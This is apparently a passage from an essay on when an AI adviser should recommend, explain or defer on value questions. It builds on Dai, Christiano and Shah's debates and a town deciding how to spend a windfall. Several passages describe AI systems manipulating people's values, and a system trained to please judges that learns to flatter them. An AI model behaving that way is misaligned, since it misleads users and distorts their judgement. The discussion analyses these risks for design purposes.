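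Wei Dai agreed that the division was useful, but he thought people need help to understand their own values and to defend them against other people's AIs. The new definition treated both tasks as matters of competence, which made them look less important and urgent than he thought they were.

Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to decide which research matters. He still wanted to discuss the problems separately, because he expected them to need different techniques. Shah's defence was that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did.

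Dai replied that this is much easier to realise than to do. An AI can't tell which actions are irreversible or high-impact without some view of what matters. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might want humanity to put all its resources into stopping space colonisation, and would count spending them on anything else as an irreversible loss. If the town council spends the windfall, it can save up again, so the choice looks financially reversible, but it may not be reversible for a child whose family has lost its home.

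Shah thought that the AI needed only a rough sense of which actions people would find crazy, so that it could ask before taking them. Employees make similar judgments when they decide what to check with their manager. But Dai thought asking was risky too, because the question itself might corrupt the person's values. The AI would therefore have to break it into smaller questions that the person could safely answer. In response, Shah proposed gradually expanding what AI systems do, with people refusing anything drastic until they had thought about it for a long time.

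The disagreement was partly about how important each problem was. Christiano guessed that work on how values change would do perhaps a tenth as much good as work on motivation. Dai thought the two risks were comparable. He added that about 20 researchers worked full time on motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody worked on the corruption of values, so even a risk one-tenth the size would justify at least two people. Christiano was happy with roughly that ratio, although they still disagreed about the size of the danger.

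They also drew opposite conclusions from public indifference. Christiano suspected the main obstacle was that most people don't care how their values change, a problem research can't fix. Dai thought this indifference made the design of AI systems more important, because persuading a few designers to protect people's values would be easier than persuading every user to ask for protection.

In a later discussion, Dai described a friend sending you a new moral argument that an AI may have written to persuade you. If your own AI can't distinguish sincere philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, you must either risk manipulation or ignore your friend. Shah expected the AI to detect that the argument was one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai answered that bad counterarguments can be persuasive too, so reading them might not be safe either. Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe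 from AI persuasion at about 1 in 1,000 and thought the risk from badly motivated AI was roughly 100 times as large. Dai thought it was only one to five times as large.

These figures are personal guesses, and no experiment could settle them. But Dai's objection holds for the town even if the larger catastrophe never happens. Waiting protects the residents' judgement only if nobody else is trying to influence it in the meantime. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI can shift people's views on public policy in one short conversation. A firm that hoped to manage the fund could use such an AI to talk to every resident while the council's own AI declined to discuss values.

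Dai's preferred remedy is to build AI systems that are as good at philosophy as at technical questions, so that a user could ask whether a message was manipulation or a good moral argument. To train such a system, developers would need judges who could tell the difference themselves. A system that learned to please those judges rather than to evaluate arguments well would be an unusually influential adviser. A safer role for the council's AI is to check the factual claims in an outsider's message and point out which options and groups it leaves out, without saying whether its conclusion is right.

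### What deferral costs

Some decisions can't wait. If evictions begin in March, a council still reflecting in April has lost part of what option A could have achieved. Christiano and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect AI systems to provide the basics according to people's current moral views. Shah's rule for emergencies was that the AI should make its best guess about what people would prefer. On a close question, however, that guess is the kind of answer deferral was meant to avoid.

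How much waiting is worth depends on whether a question is hard because the options are nearly equal or because people don't yet know which is better. In the weight model, choosing the wrong option loses the size of the score S. For the judge whose considered score is −0.16, a wrong choice loses only 0.16, so a long delay would gain very little. Suppose a council is equally undecided today, but expects a month of reflection to end at either +2 or −2, with equal probability. If it chooses today, it has a one in two chance of losing 2 points, an average loss of 1. Waiting a month is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than that.

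Refusing to answer also favours an outcome, just as a stalemate in the town favours B. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague's dishonesty and gets no answer will probably do nothing. Others will ask an AI that will answer, perhaps because its developer rewards it for pleasing people.

Factual advice also contains value choices. An adviser can correctly tell the council how many households A would get out of debt without mentioning the employer, and the council may never think to ask. Giving the cost per household may make A look generous, while giving it as a share of the whole budget may make A look affordable.

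An AI has to know something about what people value even to follow an instruction to change as little as possible. In the discussion with Shah and Dai, another researcher imagined an AI whose work slightly shifted the Earth, changing the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, that effect would be far larger than killing every human. People care about the deaths and hardly at all about the orbits, and the AI has to know this to be safe. Shah agreed, but thought the example showed only that the AI needs some knowledge of human values, which language models already have. That knowledge is probably enough to rule out disasters, but it doesn't tell an adviser how much to leave for the employer to decide.

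Shah also considered a person whose answer depends on the order in which the AI asks its questions. He suggested asking the person how they would like the AI to question them. If that didn't help, the AI could choose at random or take an average. Choosing the order at random has an advantage on value questions, because it prevents the AI from gaining by picking the order itself.

### Sorting the questions

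An AI that had to leave every value question to people couldn't say that helping the poorest residents is better than building the mayor a second house, but one that left none to them could decide how to spend the windfall. Four tests can help a designer sort the questions between these extremes.

| Test | Reason for a larger role | Reason for a smaller role |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | The same option wins clearly under opposing framings | The framing changes the winner, or nobody knows the margin |
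| Reversibility | People can undo the choice at a bearable cost | They can't undo it |
| People affected | Mainly the person asking | Many people, especially people with no say |
| Later check | Something will reveal a mistake in time to correct it | Nothing will |

The AI can recommend an option if the margin is wide, or if the other three tests all favour a larger role. It should supply only facts if the margin is narrow or unknown and the other three tests all favour a smaller role. In every other case, it should lay out the considerations on each side without choosing a side.

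To estimate the margin, a designer could ask 100 people the question before the AI has said anything about it. Half would read a framing written by supporters of one option, and half would read a framing written by supporters of the other. If at least 80 per cent of each group chose the same option, the margin would be wide enough. With groups of 50, a result of 80 per cent is uncertain by about 11 points either way, but even 69 per cent is a clear majority.

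The number of people affected should include everyone who gets the same advice. On an evenly divided question, a frame of average strength shifts support by about 8 percentage points. That matters little in one conversation, but if a million people ask the same model the same question, about 80,000 more of them will choose the option favoured by the frame. Separate human advisers would probably slant in different directions, so some of their errors would cancel out.

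An AI's advice may change people's standards, so a later check counts only if they wrote down beforehand what would show that they had made a mistake.

The AI shouldn't decide which value questions to leave to people, because an AI rewarded for winning arguments would gain by calling a close question clear. When people disagree about how large a role the AI should have in a question, they should give it the smaller role, unless the delay would itself do serious harm.

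In the windfall case, the margin is narrow and the decision affects the whole town, including people not yet born. The choice is partly reversible, since a later council could draw on the fund, but it couldn't undo an eviction. Later events will show whether the forecasts were right, but not whether the considerations were weighted correctly. The AI should therefore lay out the considerations without making a recommendation, preferably in a debate under the rules described earlier. If the council has to act before the debate is over, it could pay for emergency relief to stop this month's evictions and leave the rest of the money for the full decision.

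Suppose someone asks an AI whether to take a better-paid job far from their healthy parents. Nobody knows how much better one choice would be than the other, but the person can move back, few other people are affected, and after a year they can compare their life with what they wrote down before leaving. The AI can therefore recommend an answer if the person wants one. It should first describe the choice both as a matter of ambition and as a matter of duty, because a recommendation without reasons can sway people as much as one with reasons. The person can reduce flattery by not revealing which way they lean. If a parent were seriously ill, moving back might come too late, so the AI should only lay out the considerations.

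Many people will ask the model about similar jobs, so the developer should also check whether its recommendations across thousands of conversations lean towards careers or towards families, a pattern that no single user could notice.

**A decision that binds later generations.** Suppose the council wants to put the windfall into a trust whose rules no later council can change. The margin is unknown because most of the people affected can't be asked, and the choice is irreversible, so later residents couldn't correct a mistake they discovered. The AI should supply only facts, such as how long similar trusts have lasted, what the law allows and how much the fund might be worth in 2075. Supporters and opponents of the trust should write the list of questions together, and residents should provide the considerations themselves.

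The council could instead let residents reopen the trust's rules every 20 years. The choice would then be partly reversible, and the AI could lay out the considerations. But a future council short of money could use the same clause to spend the fund, which the trust was supposed to prevent. The decision whether to include the clause therefore also binds later generations, and the council should make it without the AI's recommendation.
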